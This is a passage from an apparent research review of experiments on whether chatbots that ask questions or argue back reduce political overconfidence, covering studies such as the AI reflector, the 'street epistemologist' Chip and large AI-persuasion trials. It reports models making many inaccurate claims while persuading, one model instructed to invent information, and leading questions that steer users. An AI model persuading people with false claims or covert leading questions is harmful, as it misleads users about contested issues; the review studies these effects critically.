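This is a problem for anyone who wants certainty to be better founded, because a method that lowers confidence in everything will also lower justified confidence. A labour economist who failed to explain a zipper might then rate her understanding of wages lower, though nothing had tested her knowledge of wages. Meyers and colleagues see the general effect as an advantage, because it would let someone challenge a person's confidence without confronting them about the belief itself.

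There is some evidence that explaining also has a more specific effect. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis, used ChatGPT to score the quality of people's explanations. The more people had overrated themselves relative to that score, the more their perceived understanding fell, but only for the things they had explained. Explaining may therefore make people feel generally ignorant and also show them where their knowledge of a particular subject runs out. Only the second effect is a correction, so a chatbot designed to reduce overconfidence about the minimum wage should ask about the minimum wage.

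Many people also give up. In Voelkel and colleagues' main study, 41% of those who had to explain mechanisms did not finish, compared with 25% of those who listed reasons. The measured drop in understanding is too small if the people who left were the ones who couldn't explain anything, and too large if they left because the task was tiresome and those who stayed were unusually reflective. Chatbot users may quit even more often, since they aren't paid to finish as these participants were.

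### Less perceived understanding, same stance

Suppose the minimum wage user rates their understanding at 6 out of 7, tries to explain how the increase would cause job losses, lowers the rating to 4, and still opposes the increase as strongly as before. By most of the definitions compared earlier, they have not been steered. The request for an explanation contained no conclusion, and a supporter would have received the same request.

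Whether the user is less overconfident depends on what they were too sure of. They probably overestimate their own knowledge less than before. But they may be just as sure that jobs will be lost, because that belief never depended on their own understanding of the mechanism. They may instead trust economists who predict large losses. People often reasonably rely on others like this, and most who rightly accept that humans are warming the climate could not explain the physics. Or the user may now be much less sure about job losses but still oppose the increase because they think government should stay out of employment contracts. In that case the exercise has worked as a neutral method should, but a researcher who measured only the user's stance would conclude that it had failed.

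The replications' ratings of understanding and extremity aren't enough to separate these possibilities. A better test would ask people before and after how likely they think various levels of job loss are, and compare their answers with a fair reading of the evidence. It should also report the direction of each stance, because unchanged extremity doesn't show that nobody moved. Someone who goes from 6 to 2 on a seven-point scale has switched sides but is just as extreme. A large one-way shift seems unlikely after a request that favours neither side, but it would be easy to check.

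A drop in perceived understanding may also affect how people respond to arguments and expert opinion. Humiston randomly varied whether people explained a policy and whether they read a persuasive argument, expecting that failing to explain the policy would make them easier to persuade. Instead, people who had explained the policy first changed their position less. In *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* (2020), Meyers and colleagues told people what either professional economists or members of the public thought about an economic issue. After failing to explain something, people moved further towards the economists' consensus than towards an identical consensus among the public. It made no difference whether they had tried to explain the issue itself or how a helicopter takes off.

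The two results are compatible if feeling ignorant makes people warier of arguments, which they must judge for themselves, but more willing to defer to experts. No experiment here tests this explanation directly. If it is right, a chatbot that asks for an explanation and then gives its own opinion could influence users more than one that only gives its opinion, at least if they regard it as an expert. Its questions would be neutral but would still make those users more willing to accept whatever opinion followed.

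Feeling ignorant about policies does not seem to make people more tolerant. People tend to be more prejudiced against groups whose political views they see as unlike their own, and Voelkel and colleagues hoped that explaining policies would weaken this link. An initial experiment with 296 people suggested that it did among political moderates, but a larger study designed to check that finding did not reproduce it.

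### When the model does the explaining

Most people who ask a chatbot about the minimum wage want it to explain the policy to them. The explanation could teach them something, but it could also make them feel they understand more than they do. Yılmaz describes experiments in which Sloman and Rabb told people about newly discovered natural phenomena. People rated their understanding higher when they heard that scientists understood the phenomenon, even though they had learned nothing about how it worked. The effect disappeared when people heard that they had no access to the scientists' explanation. A chatbot gives people access to a great many explanations, so it might also inflate their sense of understanding.

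*Overconfidence without Understanding* tested this with 102 university students, who predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, then wrote explanations and rated them. One group had first put the questions to a customized ChatGPT that gave answers the researchers had prepared. Another group received the same texts directly, and a third received nothing. The gap between prediction and self-rating was largest in the chatbot group. Human coders and text measures also found that this group's explanations were less accurate than those of the students who got the texts directly.

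The two groups read identical material, so any real difference between them must come from how it was delivered. Perhaps students read a passage more carefully than a reply in a chat. Each group had only about 34 students, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. When the students in the chatbot group had to write their own explanation, they found that they understood less than they had thought. A chatbot could include that step by explaining the CBO's estimates and then asking the user to explain them back.

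*Learning Through Dialogue* shows how people can become more confident that they understand a policy question without learning correspondingly more about it. In the study, 152 participants had 397 political conversations with a model that acted as a tutor, working from a fixed set of news articles. Users' confidence in their understanding of the issue rose more when explanation made up a larger share of the model's replies, but that share had no significant overall link with how much they learned (*p* = 0.10). The paper describes explanation as helping knowledge indirectly, by getting users more engaged, but the coefficient it reports for that indirect path is negative, which suggests that more explanation went with slightly less learning, if anything.

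The amount of explanation wasn't randomly assigned, and users who asked for more may have differed from the others to begin with, so this doesn't show that explaining made people overconfident. Longer conversations were associated with greater knowledge gains among users who wrote more reflectively or already felt capable of understanding politics, but had no clear benefit for other users.

A feeling of understanding can also increase people's trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people looked at charts showing how an AI system makes decisions, with and without explanations written by a language model. The explanations raised perceived understanding and trust, and people whose perceived understanding rose more also gained more trust. The study was not about politics, and the added trust may have been deserved. But if clear prose has the same effect when the content is wrong, a fluent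 chatbot could make users trust its account of the minimum wage without giving them a way to check it.

People can still learn about political issues by researching them with a chatbot. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the UK AI Security Institute's trials. The first had 1,147 participants and covered climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Researching an issue made participants agree more with true claims about it and less with false ones, compared with issues they hadn't researched. The estimated effect was 0.26 in the researchers' statistical model, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed it by only 0.02. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for search engine users.

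The words "as effectively" are slightly too strong. The plausible range for the difference between chatbots and search ran from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat any difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible, and they note that their range extends past this band on both sides. The range would have to fit inside the band to show that the two methods are equivalent. The trial found no sign that chatbots teach people less than search engines do, but it doesn't rule out a difference as large as half the benefit of doing the research at all.

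In further trials with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction detectably changed average belief in true and false claims. This is only weak evidence that the model didn't sway people, because persuasion in opposite directions would largely cancel out in the average.

The beliefs moved towards the truth, which is important for overconfidence because becoming less certain doesn't by itself tell people which claims are true. However, the trials don't show how sure people were. On a scale of agreement from 1 to 7, a user who drops from 7 to 5 on a false claim has become less sure of a mistaken belief, while one who drops from 4 to 2 has gone from undecided to fairly sure that the claim is false. Both changes lower the average by the same amount.

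Researching an issue also made people agree more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones. Chatbots and search engines had almost the same effect (the estimated difference was again 0.02). Both would count as steering under the definition that forbids any net shift, but not under a looser one if the shift came from accurate information that people would still endorse after examining it. Testing that would require tracking which facts changed people's minds, then showing them what the chatbot or search results had left out.

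## Chatbots that ask questions instead of arguing

A questioning chatbot has the user explain how a policy such as the minimum wage works, rather than giving its own account. It asks what the user knows, what they are assuming, and how an opponent would reason, while supplying little evidence and no conclusion. If the user becomes less sure, it should be because they found a gap in their own case.

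The idea of asking questions instead of arguing goes back to Plato, whose Socrates compared his questioning to midwifery because it helped people bring out their own ideas. People can question themselves, but they may not do it well. The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning developed mainly for arguing with others, so people who think alone tend to collect support for what they already believe. A chatbot could interrupt this by asking about something other than that support.

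### The AI reflector's instructions

Li and colleagues call their questioning chatbot an AI reflector. They wrote its prompt to prepare people for a group discussion, and many of the rules are meant to stop the chatbot from arguing with users or letting them rehearse their case. It may ask once about the main reason for a user's view, but should not keep asking for more reasons on the same side. This limit is sensible because people tend to hold a belief more strongly after justifying it. The chatbot can then ask the user to explain, step by step, how the policy would lead to its supposed effect.

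The chatbot should ask a question only if the answer would deepen the user's thinking, so some of its replies are observations. It has no web access, and when users want a fact, it suggests a search they could run. In the last two minutes of the seven-minute conversation, it sums up the user's view.

In an invented example, a user who rates a $15 minimum wage at 2 out of 7 writes that it will destroy jobs. The chatbot asks how a higher wage would lead to someone losing a job. The user says restaurants run on thin margins, so they would have to let people go. The chatbot asks what else a restaurant could do. The user suggests raising prices, but admits not knowing how much more customers would pay. Without praising this answer, the chatbot asks how a supporter of the increase might see the same restaurant, and the user guesses that a supporter would expect better-paid staff to stay longer.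 The chatbot ends by summarizing the user's reason for opposing the increase, which is concern about jobs at small businesses, and the user's assumption that those businesses can't raise prices much. After this summary, the user still rates the policy at 2.

This user has found an assumption they hadn't noticed, but has learned nothing about whether restaurants do raise prices, because the chatbot doesn't provide evidence.

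### Certainty did not fall

Li and colleagues tested the reflector on three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes), police use of live facial recognition in public, and an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. Each participant read a neutral primer on one policy and rated their agreement with it. They then spent seven minutes with the chatbot, the written questions or the irrelevant video. Next, they answered a survey, discussed the policy by text for ten minutes in groups of three, and answered the survey again. Of the 391 groups, 128 used the chatbot, 132 answered the written questions and 131 watched the video.

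The table shows the average differences between conditions just before the discussion. Extremity runs from 0 to 3 and everything else from 1 to 7. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| | Chatbot minus video | Written questions minus video | Chatbot minus written questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.12 | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| Perceived understanding | −0.03 | −0.30* | +0.27* |
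| Extremity | +0.06 | +0.13* | −0.07 |
| Empathy with opponents | +0.12 | −0.11 | +0.23* |
| Understanding of opponents' reasons | +0.24* | −0.01 | +0.25* |

The chatbot did not make people less certain of their position. Their average certainty on a seven-point scale was higher than that of people who had watched the video, by 0.12 points before the discussion and 0.04 after it, but neither difference was statistically significant. The plausible range for the first difference was −0.10 to 0.34, so the chatbot is unlikely to have lowered average certainty by more than a tenth of a point.

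This is direct evidence against the second premise, at least for this chatbot. But people reported how certain they were about their "current position on this policy", which mixes forecasts with values. The survey could therefore have missed a fall in certainty about the forecasts alone. An average could also hide a fall among overconfident people and a rise among hesitant ones.

The written questions, by contrast, lowered perceived understanding (*d* = −0.20), and the difference was just as large after the discussion. Yet people who answered them were no less certain than those who watched the video, and their stances were more extreme (*d* = 0.14). By Fernbach and colleagues' argument, people who feel they understand less should become less certain and more moderate, but neither happened. The evidence for greater extremity is weak, because the difference only just reached significance (*p*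 = 0.041), was one of 18 comparisons the researchers made at that stage without correcting for multiple testing, and had disappeared by the end of the discussion. The results also do not show that the chatbot prevents people from becoming more extreme, because its users did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

The chatbot covered the same ground as the written questions but left perceived understanding unchanged, perhaps because it didn't ask every user what they didn't know. About 42% of people who answered the written questions explicitly admitted a gap in their knowledge, compared with about 22% of chatbot users. In both conditions, people who admitted a gap rated their understanding at about 4.2 out of 7, while video watchers averaged 4.9. Li and colleagues conclude that the people who admitted a gap account for the whole reduction in perceived understanding in both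 conditions. But chatbot users as a whole showed no reduction, because those who admitted no gap rated themselves slightly above the video watchers. Perhaps the chatbot's questions mostly revealed which users already felt they understood little.

A designer who wanted to lower perceived understanding could have the chatbot ask everyone directly what they don't know. It is unclear whether that would be an improvement. Li and colleagues say the written questions reduced overconfidence about policy knowledge, but they did not test what participants knew, so the lower ratings may or may not have been more accurate.

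### Better discussions

The reflector did improve the group discussions, which was its main purpose. Li and colleagues scored each message with the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed for parliamentary debates. Messages score higher for giving reasons, showing respect for other people and their arguments, and trying to find common ground. A message like "I'm against it" scores low. Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than groups that had watched the video (*d* = 0.31) and groups that had answered the written questions (*d* = 0.27). About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The written questions made no detectable difference compared with the video.

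The improvement appeared in groups that included both supporters and opponents (*d* = 0.38) but not in one-sided groups (*d* = 0.04). The researchers had tried to put both sides in every group, but too many participants agreed about facial recognition and public broadcasting. With only 88 one-sided groups, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Gemma both ran the reflector and scored the discussions, so its scores might have been biased towards the kind of talk it had encouraged. Scores from Gemini, another Google model, correlated closely with Gemma's across groups (*r* = 0.88). Human raters checked 108 messages, and their total scores agreed reasonably well with Gemma's (*r* = 0.70), but their scores on respect for groups barely correlated with Gemma's (*r* = 0.05). The overall improvement is therefore more believable than an improvement in any one component.

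A participant can score high without becoming less certain. One participant opposed facial recognition as strongly as the scale allowed, both before and after talking to the chatbot. The chatbot asked how a supporter concerned with public safety would answer the participant's worries about privacy. In the group discussion, the participant granted that the technology could help catch criminals and find missing people, but still thought the risk of misuse was too great. Li and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their results, so it may not be typical.

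Chatbot users also said they understood their opponents' reasons better than people who watched the video did (*d* = 0.16). This effect may well have lasted after the discussion, since the estimated difference barely changed, from 0.24 points to 0.21. The estimate had become less precise, however, and the difference was no longer significant at that point, when the paper describes the three conditions as having converged.

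The mix of views in a group seems to have affected extremity more than how people had prepared. During the discussion, average extremity rose by 0.32 points in one-sided groups and by only 0.04 in mixed ones. The rise in one-sided groups was smallest among chatbot users, but not by a statistically significant margin. The distance between the two most extreme members of a group shrank in every condition, by 0.56 points after the chatbot, 0.45 after the written questions and 0.37 after the video. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot prepared people to build deeper consensus, but they report no test of whether the differences between these three figures are statistically significant.

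### Did the reflector steer anyone?

The reflector didn't make people less certain, but it did lead some to reconsider. Before the discussion, 30.1% of chatbot users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0% of people who answered the written questions and 17.4% of those who watched the video. The video group gives a rough idea of how often people change their answer anyway. Chatbot users were also about twice as likely to switch between supporting a policy, opposing it and being neutral (13.8%, against 7.4% for the written questions and 6.4% for the video).

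The other groups caught up during the discussion. By the end, people's ratings had moved from where they started by an average of 0.73 points in the chatbot group, 0.76 in the written-questions group and 0.79 in the video group. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the reflector "does not systematically steer or over-influence participants".

That doesn't follow, because these figures are absolute changes, which omit direction. The chatbot could have pushed most people the same way while people in the other conditions moved just as far, some in each direction.

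The results on direction are more useful. Between the first and last ratings, participants moved an average of 0.34 points against facial recognition and 0.33 points against Medicaid work requirements, and they hardly moved on public broadcasting. According to Li and colleagues, the direction of change did not differ between conditions. If people who had only watched a video also turned against the two policies, the chatbot was probably not the cause. This is evidence against a large, lasting push from the chatbot. But the paper doesn't include separate figures for each condition, and with about 130 people per policy per condition, a modest push on a single policy would be hard to detect.

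Another problem is that participants gave their final ratings after ten minutes of talking to other people, who could have undone some of the chatbot's influence. Chatbot users moved 0.42 points on average during the reflection and 0.55 during the discussion. That adds up to 0.97, yet they finished an average of only 0.73 points from where they began, so some of them must have moved one way and then back. The same happened to a lesser extent among the video watchers.

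Most people who talk politics with a chatbot don't join a group discussion afterwards, so the important result for them is the change between the first and second ratings. Li and colleagues report only the absolute change between those ratings. They could check for steering by calculating the average signed change for each policy and condition from their existing ratings.

Some of the influence may have come from outside the conversation. When participants asked for facts, the chatbot told them to look them up, and 22 of the 53 people who got this advice said they had searched. Those 22 changed their ratings by an average of 0.76 points, much more than chatbot users in general. The group was small, and because its members chose whether to search, they may have been readier to change their minds. But if searching did cause the change, search results could steer users even when the chatbot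 is neutral.

### What a question can smuggle in

A question can favour one side without stating a conclusion. For example, asking "How many restaurants would close?" implies that some would. A closing summary can do the same by focusing on one side's doubts.

One conversation that Li and colleagues published shows how hard it is to separate asking questions from arguing. A participant who mildly supported Medicaid work requirements said that people who want government assistance should contribute to society, and later called health the greatest source of wealth. The chatbot observed that health can be a prerequisite for work and asked how this fitted with the participant's principle. The participant could now see something circular in asking people to work for the health care they need in order to work, and had become slightly less supportive by the end of the group discussion.

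The chatbot's question built on the participant's own remark, and its prompt allowed it to raise a competing consideration. But the question also contained an argument against the policy. Judging whether that was fair requires checking whether opponents of work requirements got equally pointed questions. Researchers could test this by having another model play supporters and opponents with mirrored opinions, then counting how often the chatbot challenged each. Li and colleagues instead asked the users, most of whom considered the chatbot neutral, but users didn't know what it had asked people on the other side.

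A model can also cause a net shift in people's views when nobody has assigned it a side. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied 616 people in the UK, most of whom had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o about feminism. Participants rated feminism from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). Those who talked to a model with no assigned stance ended up about 0.37 points closer to "not far enough" than people who had only recorded their own views. The researchers call this version non-directive, but it was free to argue, and in 73% of conversations it brought up evidence or examples that the user had not mentioned. The result therefore doesn't show that questions alone steer people.

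Frantzi and colleagues also looked for leading questions, which presuppose a premise and guide the user to confirm it. The model used them more often when it had to maintain that feminism had gone too far than when it had to maintain the opposite. It also introduced new evidence less often in the first case, so a model may substitute leading questions when it has fewer arguments to offer.

### The street epistemologist

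Street epistemology is a way of talking with people about how they came to believe something and whether that method is reliable. In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) had a GPT-4 chatbot called Chip do this without stating any facts or opinions. They asked Americans to rate their agreement with seven conspiracy theories from 0 to 10, and for each believer chose a theory that the person had rated 6 or higher. Participants then either talked to Chip for about five minutes, wrote down their reservations about the theory, or wrote down their reasons for believing it. Another group wrote down their reservations about an ordinary food claim, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism.

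All four groups agreed less with their claim afterwards, and none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, the effects of talking to the chatbot Chip and listing reasons for the belief in a text box differed by only about 0.03 points.

It isn't clear that either of them had much effect. Everyone in the study completed some kind of reflection, so nobody knows how far agreement would have fallen without it. Some fall was likely anyway because of regression to the mean, since the researchers had selected people for their high ratings. A person who normally rates a theory at 5 but happened to answer 7 that day would get into the study and probably answer lower the second time. This would also help explain why agreement fell even among people who listed reasons for their belief, an exercise that often strengthens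 beliefs.

Chip's instructions are also less even-handed than the AI reflector's. Chip is told to guide users towards contradictions in their beliefs, ask about their reservations, and highlight in its summary where they showed willingness to reconsider. Few people would object to this when the belief is that school shootings were staged. On the minimum wage, a similar chatbot would treat supporters and opponents alike, but it would try to weaken whatever they believed, including the economist's well-founded forecast. Meyer and colleagues warn that reflection could also weaken true beliefs, and agreement with the food claims fell about as much as agreement with the conspiracy theories.

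The people with the firmest beliefs may be the hardest to reach. Meyer and colleagues found no significant change among participants who said it was extremely important to them that their view was accurate. The researchers suspect that these participants were really expressing confidence that their view was accurate. They also found no significant change among the participants most inclined to see conspiracies.

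### Teaching humility

Other recent trials have measured intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong, instead of certainty about a particular claim. In an experiment reported in *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), people commented on posts that challenged their views on abortion, climate change or immigration. For a randomly chosen half, a model held back any comment that did not express humility and suggested how to make it humbler. The comments these people posted showed more humility. But they could post the model's suggested wording unchanged, so the improvement may reflect the model's writing more than how sure they were.

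*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) tested a chatbot closer to the Socratic model. The study randomly assigned 400 people to talk with the chatbot about intellectual humility or to have an unrelated conversation of the same length. The chatbot first taught the main ideas: knowing the limits of one's knowledge, being open to opposing views, and revising beliefs in light of evidence. It then asked questions to help people apply these ideas to situations, including ones from their own lives.

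On a seven-point questionnaire, self-rated humility rose by 0.26 points in the humility group and 0.07 in the other group, a moderate difference of about 0.46 standard deviations. The gap was the same size two weeks later. About 14.5% of people in the humility group improved by more than measurement error would easily explain, compared with 4.5% in the other group. The effect did not differ detectably between Democrats, Republicans and independents, which is encouraging for a method meant to treat the parties alike.

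However, the chatbot had taught participants that humility is valuable just before they rated their own humility, so some may have given the answer they had learned was better. A brief wish to please is a less likely explanation because the difference lasted, but people can remember for two weeks which answer sounds better. Mahjabin and Baten also did not measure certainty about any policy, so a participant could agree more strongly that their beliefs might be wrong and remain just as sure that a higher minimum wage would destroy jobs.

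## Chatbots that argue the other side

Unlike a chatbot that only asks questions, one that argues back can give the minimum wage user new information by citing the studies that found little or no job loss, and it can answer objections as the user raises them. But arguing favours a conclusion. This matters less if an overconfident user keeps the same stance and becomes less sure of it, which is an improvement. If the chatbot wins the user over, the user may hold the opposite view just as firmly as the old one.

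### A small fall in confidence

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports the experiment closest to this question. The researchers randomly assigned 1,968 people to conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to strengthen a view the person had stated, tried to weaken it, or talked about something non-political. On issues including housing, immigration and economic policy, the conversations lowered people's confidence in their beliefs, and the effect lasted for up to 21 days. The researchers found no sign that the model could raise confidence.

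Sevi and Mekik's *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It* appears to describe the same experiment. It reports an average fall of about 4 percentage points after three rounds of messages. The sample is the 1,293 adults who took part in both the conversation and a follow-up 10 to 21 days later. If 1,968 people began the experiment, about a third did not come back, so the evidence that the effect lasted is weaker than the evidence that it occurred.

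The two accounts describe the comparison group differently. In one, its members discussed something non-political, while in the other the model engaged neutrally with their political views. The four points would come closer to measuring the effect of arguing if the comparison was a neutral political conversation, because with a non-political chat they would also include the effect of thinking about the issue for a few minutes.

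A four-point drop in confidence is a small correction for someone who is badly overconfident, but it helps them much more than it harms someone who is well calibrated. If a person who is right six times in ten goes from 90% to 86% sure of each forecast, their Brier score improves from 0.33 to 0.31. For an economist who is right nine times in ten, the same drop worsens the score only from 0.090 to 0.092.

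The scale may partly explain why attempts to weaken people's views worked and attempts to strengthen them didn't. Someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can lose 90 points but gain only 10. People may also have already heard most of the arguments for their own side.

Both accounts report confidence but give no separate result for stance. If the question asked how confident people were in their original view, a four-point drop could mean that everyone became slightly less sure, or that one person in twenty went from 90 to 10 and nobody else changed.

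### Less sure, or on the other side?

A few other experiments can distinguish these outcomes. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. A model turned each answer into a single statement, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). In the standard version of the first experiment, GPT-4 then argued against the theory, and the average rating fell from 80.5 to 69.6.

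About one in six people who started above 50 ended below it. A person who goes from 80 to 20 has changed sides but is as certain as before. If one in six did that and nobody else moved, the average would fall by 10 points, which is almost the whole effect. But many more people than that lowered their rating, including 584 of the 1,058 who heard evidence and explained their answer afterwards. So most of the people who moved seem to have become less sure without switching sides.

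People switched more often on economic policy. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to persuade each person of the economists' view in three rounds of messages. In the group that went straight into the conversation, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.2 points on a 0-to-4 scale. About 34% of people went from at least moderate agreement to none, or to the economists' view.

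Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* similarly reports that conversations with ChatGPT made people less certain of false or unsupported political beliefs, and that 29% switched to a more accurate belief. Certainty fell for every Democratic-aligned belief in the study and for most Republican-aligned ones, but not for those about the causes of climate change or the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. The same method can therefore correct one side more than the other.

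Counterarguments evidently both lower people's confidence and change their conclusions, in proportions that vary between studies. None of these results show how sure people were of their new position after changing sides. A user who goes from 90% sure that a wage rise would cost millions of jobs to 90% sure that it would cost none is still overconfident.

### More claims, more persuasion

Most research on arguing chatbots measures only how much they change people's agreement with a statement. The largest such study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model for about nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

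The researchers randomly varied the strategy in the model's prompt. Telling a model only to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views by 8.3 points on average, while a prompt that emphasized facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Deep canvassing, a style of long, sympathetic conversation that human campaigners use, did worse than the basic instruction to persuade. Personalizing the arguments added less than one point.

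The strategies that produced more factual claims also persuaded more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim in a conversation, but their claims were less accurate. In a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, 62% of claims were accurate under the prompt that emphasized facts, compared with 78% under the others. False claims don't seem to have been the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because models get more claims wrong when they produce many quickly.

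*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with expert debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group shifted people's agreement compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the models shifted it than the debaters did.

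| Persuader | Effect (points out of 100) | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. They then made about 50% more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

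The gap closed when the researchers limited a model to the debaters' speed and message length. Debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per message, while the models wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly. Under the debaters' limits, the model made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The models' advantage therefore seems to come mainly from the amount of information they can supply.

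This is a poor way to reduce overconfidence, because people could not tell which claims were true. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied (*r* = 0.05), and feeling that they had learned a lot was linked as strongly to false claims as to true ones. A user could leave such a conversation doubting a well-founded belief while feeling better informed.

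The conversations led some people to switch sides, as well as changing how strongly people supported a position. Among people who initially opposed the position the model argued for, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% when humans did the persuading. A chatbot that did this for only one side of a policy question would be steering users' conclusions by almost any definition.

Much of the effect wears off. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the comparison with human experts, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading makes manipulation less worrying, but a useful correction might fade just as fast.

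*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) examined whether GPT-4 could change Americans' views with or without supplying arguments. One experiment covered immigration (1,862 people) and another covered school education (1,819). GPT-4 wrote a general message, wrote a message tailored to the person, argued over six turns, or conducted a motivational interview, a counselling technique in which the interviewer draws out people's own reasons for changing. In the interview, the model asked about what participants had said and added no new information or arguments.

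The motivational interview was often the weakest approach, although the researchers had predicted it would work best, and it had no significant effect on immigration views. The other approaches generally moved people by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that their questioning chatbot did not lower certainty. However, the motivational interview was meant to win people over to a particular side, which shows that a chatbot can ask questions with an agenda and still have little effect.

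### Opposing everyone

A designer might try to make counterargument fair by having the chatbot argue against whatever each user believes. Opponents of the wage rise would hear about poverty, and supporters would hear about job losses. This would treat both sides the same way, but the average stance could still move if it did not start at the midpoint.

In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel report an experiment with 1,035 Americans. A chatbot argued against each person's most polarized view on a topic such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine. One version argued bluntly, and another hedged, acknowledged the person's points and asked questions while still disagreeing. A comparison group instead had a pleasant, non-political chat.

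People who heard counterarguments ended up with less extreme views than the comparison group. Compared with the blunt chatbot, the listening style made people warmer towards those who disagreed with them, more willing to talk to them, and more aware of the limits of their own knowledge. The arguments seem to have changed people's stances and the listening style their humility, so a chatbot could perhaps influence the two separately, though intellectual humility is not the same as certainty about a policy. A designer who cared only about overconfidence might keep the listening style and drop the push towards the other side, but nobody in this study tried that.

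Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, reports a larger effect. In a representative American sample, conversations with a chatbot reduced polarization over the war in Ukraine by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted a month. A second experiment, on immigration, compared the chatbot with paid human persuaders and with a fixed text. Another version of the paper reports that all three brought people about 10 points closer to moderate positions, with no significant difference between them, so a fixed text might be enough. People enjoyed talking to the chatbot more.

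Measuring success by how close people are to a moderate position assumes that moderate positions are better, even for someone with good reasons for a strong view. Hruschka and Appel accept a version of this point. They say reducing polarization is not a reasonable goal when one side's position runs counter to democratic principles, and they limit their aim to other disputes.

Users may also respond differently depending on who argues which side. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans argue about issues such as postal voting and oil drilling. Some defended their own view against a chatbot that opposed it. Others played devil's advocate, attacking their own view while the chatbot defended it. Small comparison groups wrote essays alone.

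Based on classroom research on debating, the researchers expected playing devil's advocate to reduce hostility between the two sides more than defending one's own view, but the opposite happened. People who defended their own view also moved further towards the other side than the devil's advocates did (*d* = 0.20), and further than people who wrote an essay for their own side (*d* = 0.43), though only 58 people wrote essays of either kind. This is most likely because people who defended their view heard arguments against it, while the devil's advocates heard a fluent case for what they already believed. Defending a belief can strengthen it, but hearing an opponent's replies can apparently outweigh that effect.

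Zhu and colleagues treated any movement towards the other side as depolarization. By that measure, someone who goes from strong support to strong opposition has depolarized more than someone who becomes unsure. The study did not report how certain participants were, so it can't show whether the chatbot produced doubt or new convictions.

### Informing instead of persuading

If the problem with counterargument is that the chatbot is told to persuade people, one could instead tell it to inform them and let them draw their own conclusions. Costello and colleagues tested this in their first experiment, along with other changes to the standard conversation. The table shows how far the average belief in a conspiracy theory fell.

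| Version | Fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard: argue against the theory with evidence | 10.9 |
| Inform, don't persuade | 11.6 |
| Keep replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Tell people beforehand that the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence was clearly weaker than the standard one. In that version, the model told stories and appealed to people's feelings about the victims of events such as the September 11 attacks. In a second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated subject, so regression to the mean explains little of the effect. A single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of the full conversation.

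The first experiment was too small to show that informing works exactly as well as persuading. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of six or seven points, which is more than half of the standard effect. Still, the model clearly kept some influence when it was instructed to inform. The prompt no longer asked it to persuade, but still asked for relevant facts and counterarguments. Nearly all the relevant facts count against a theory such as a faked moon landing, so the evidence itself persuaded people.

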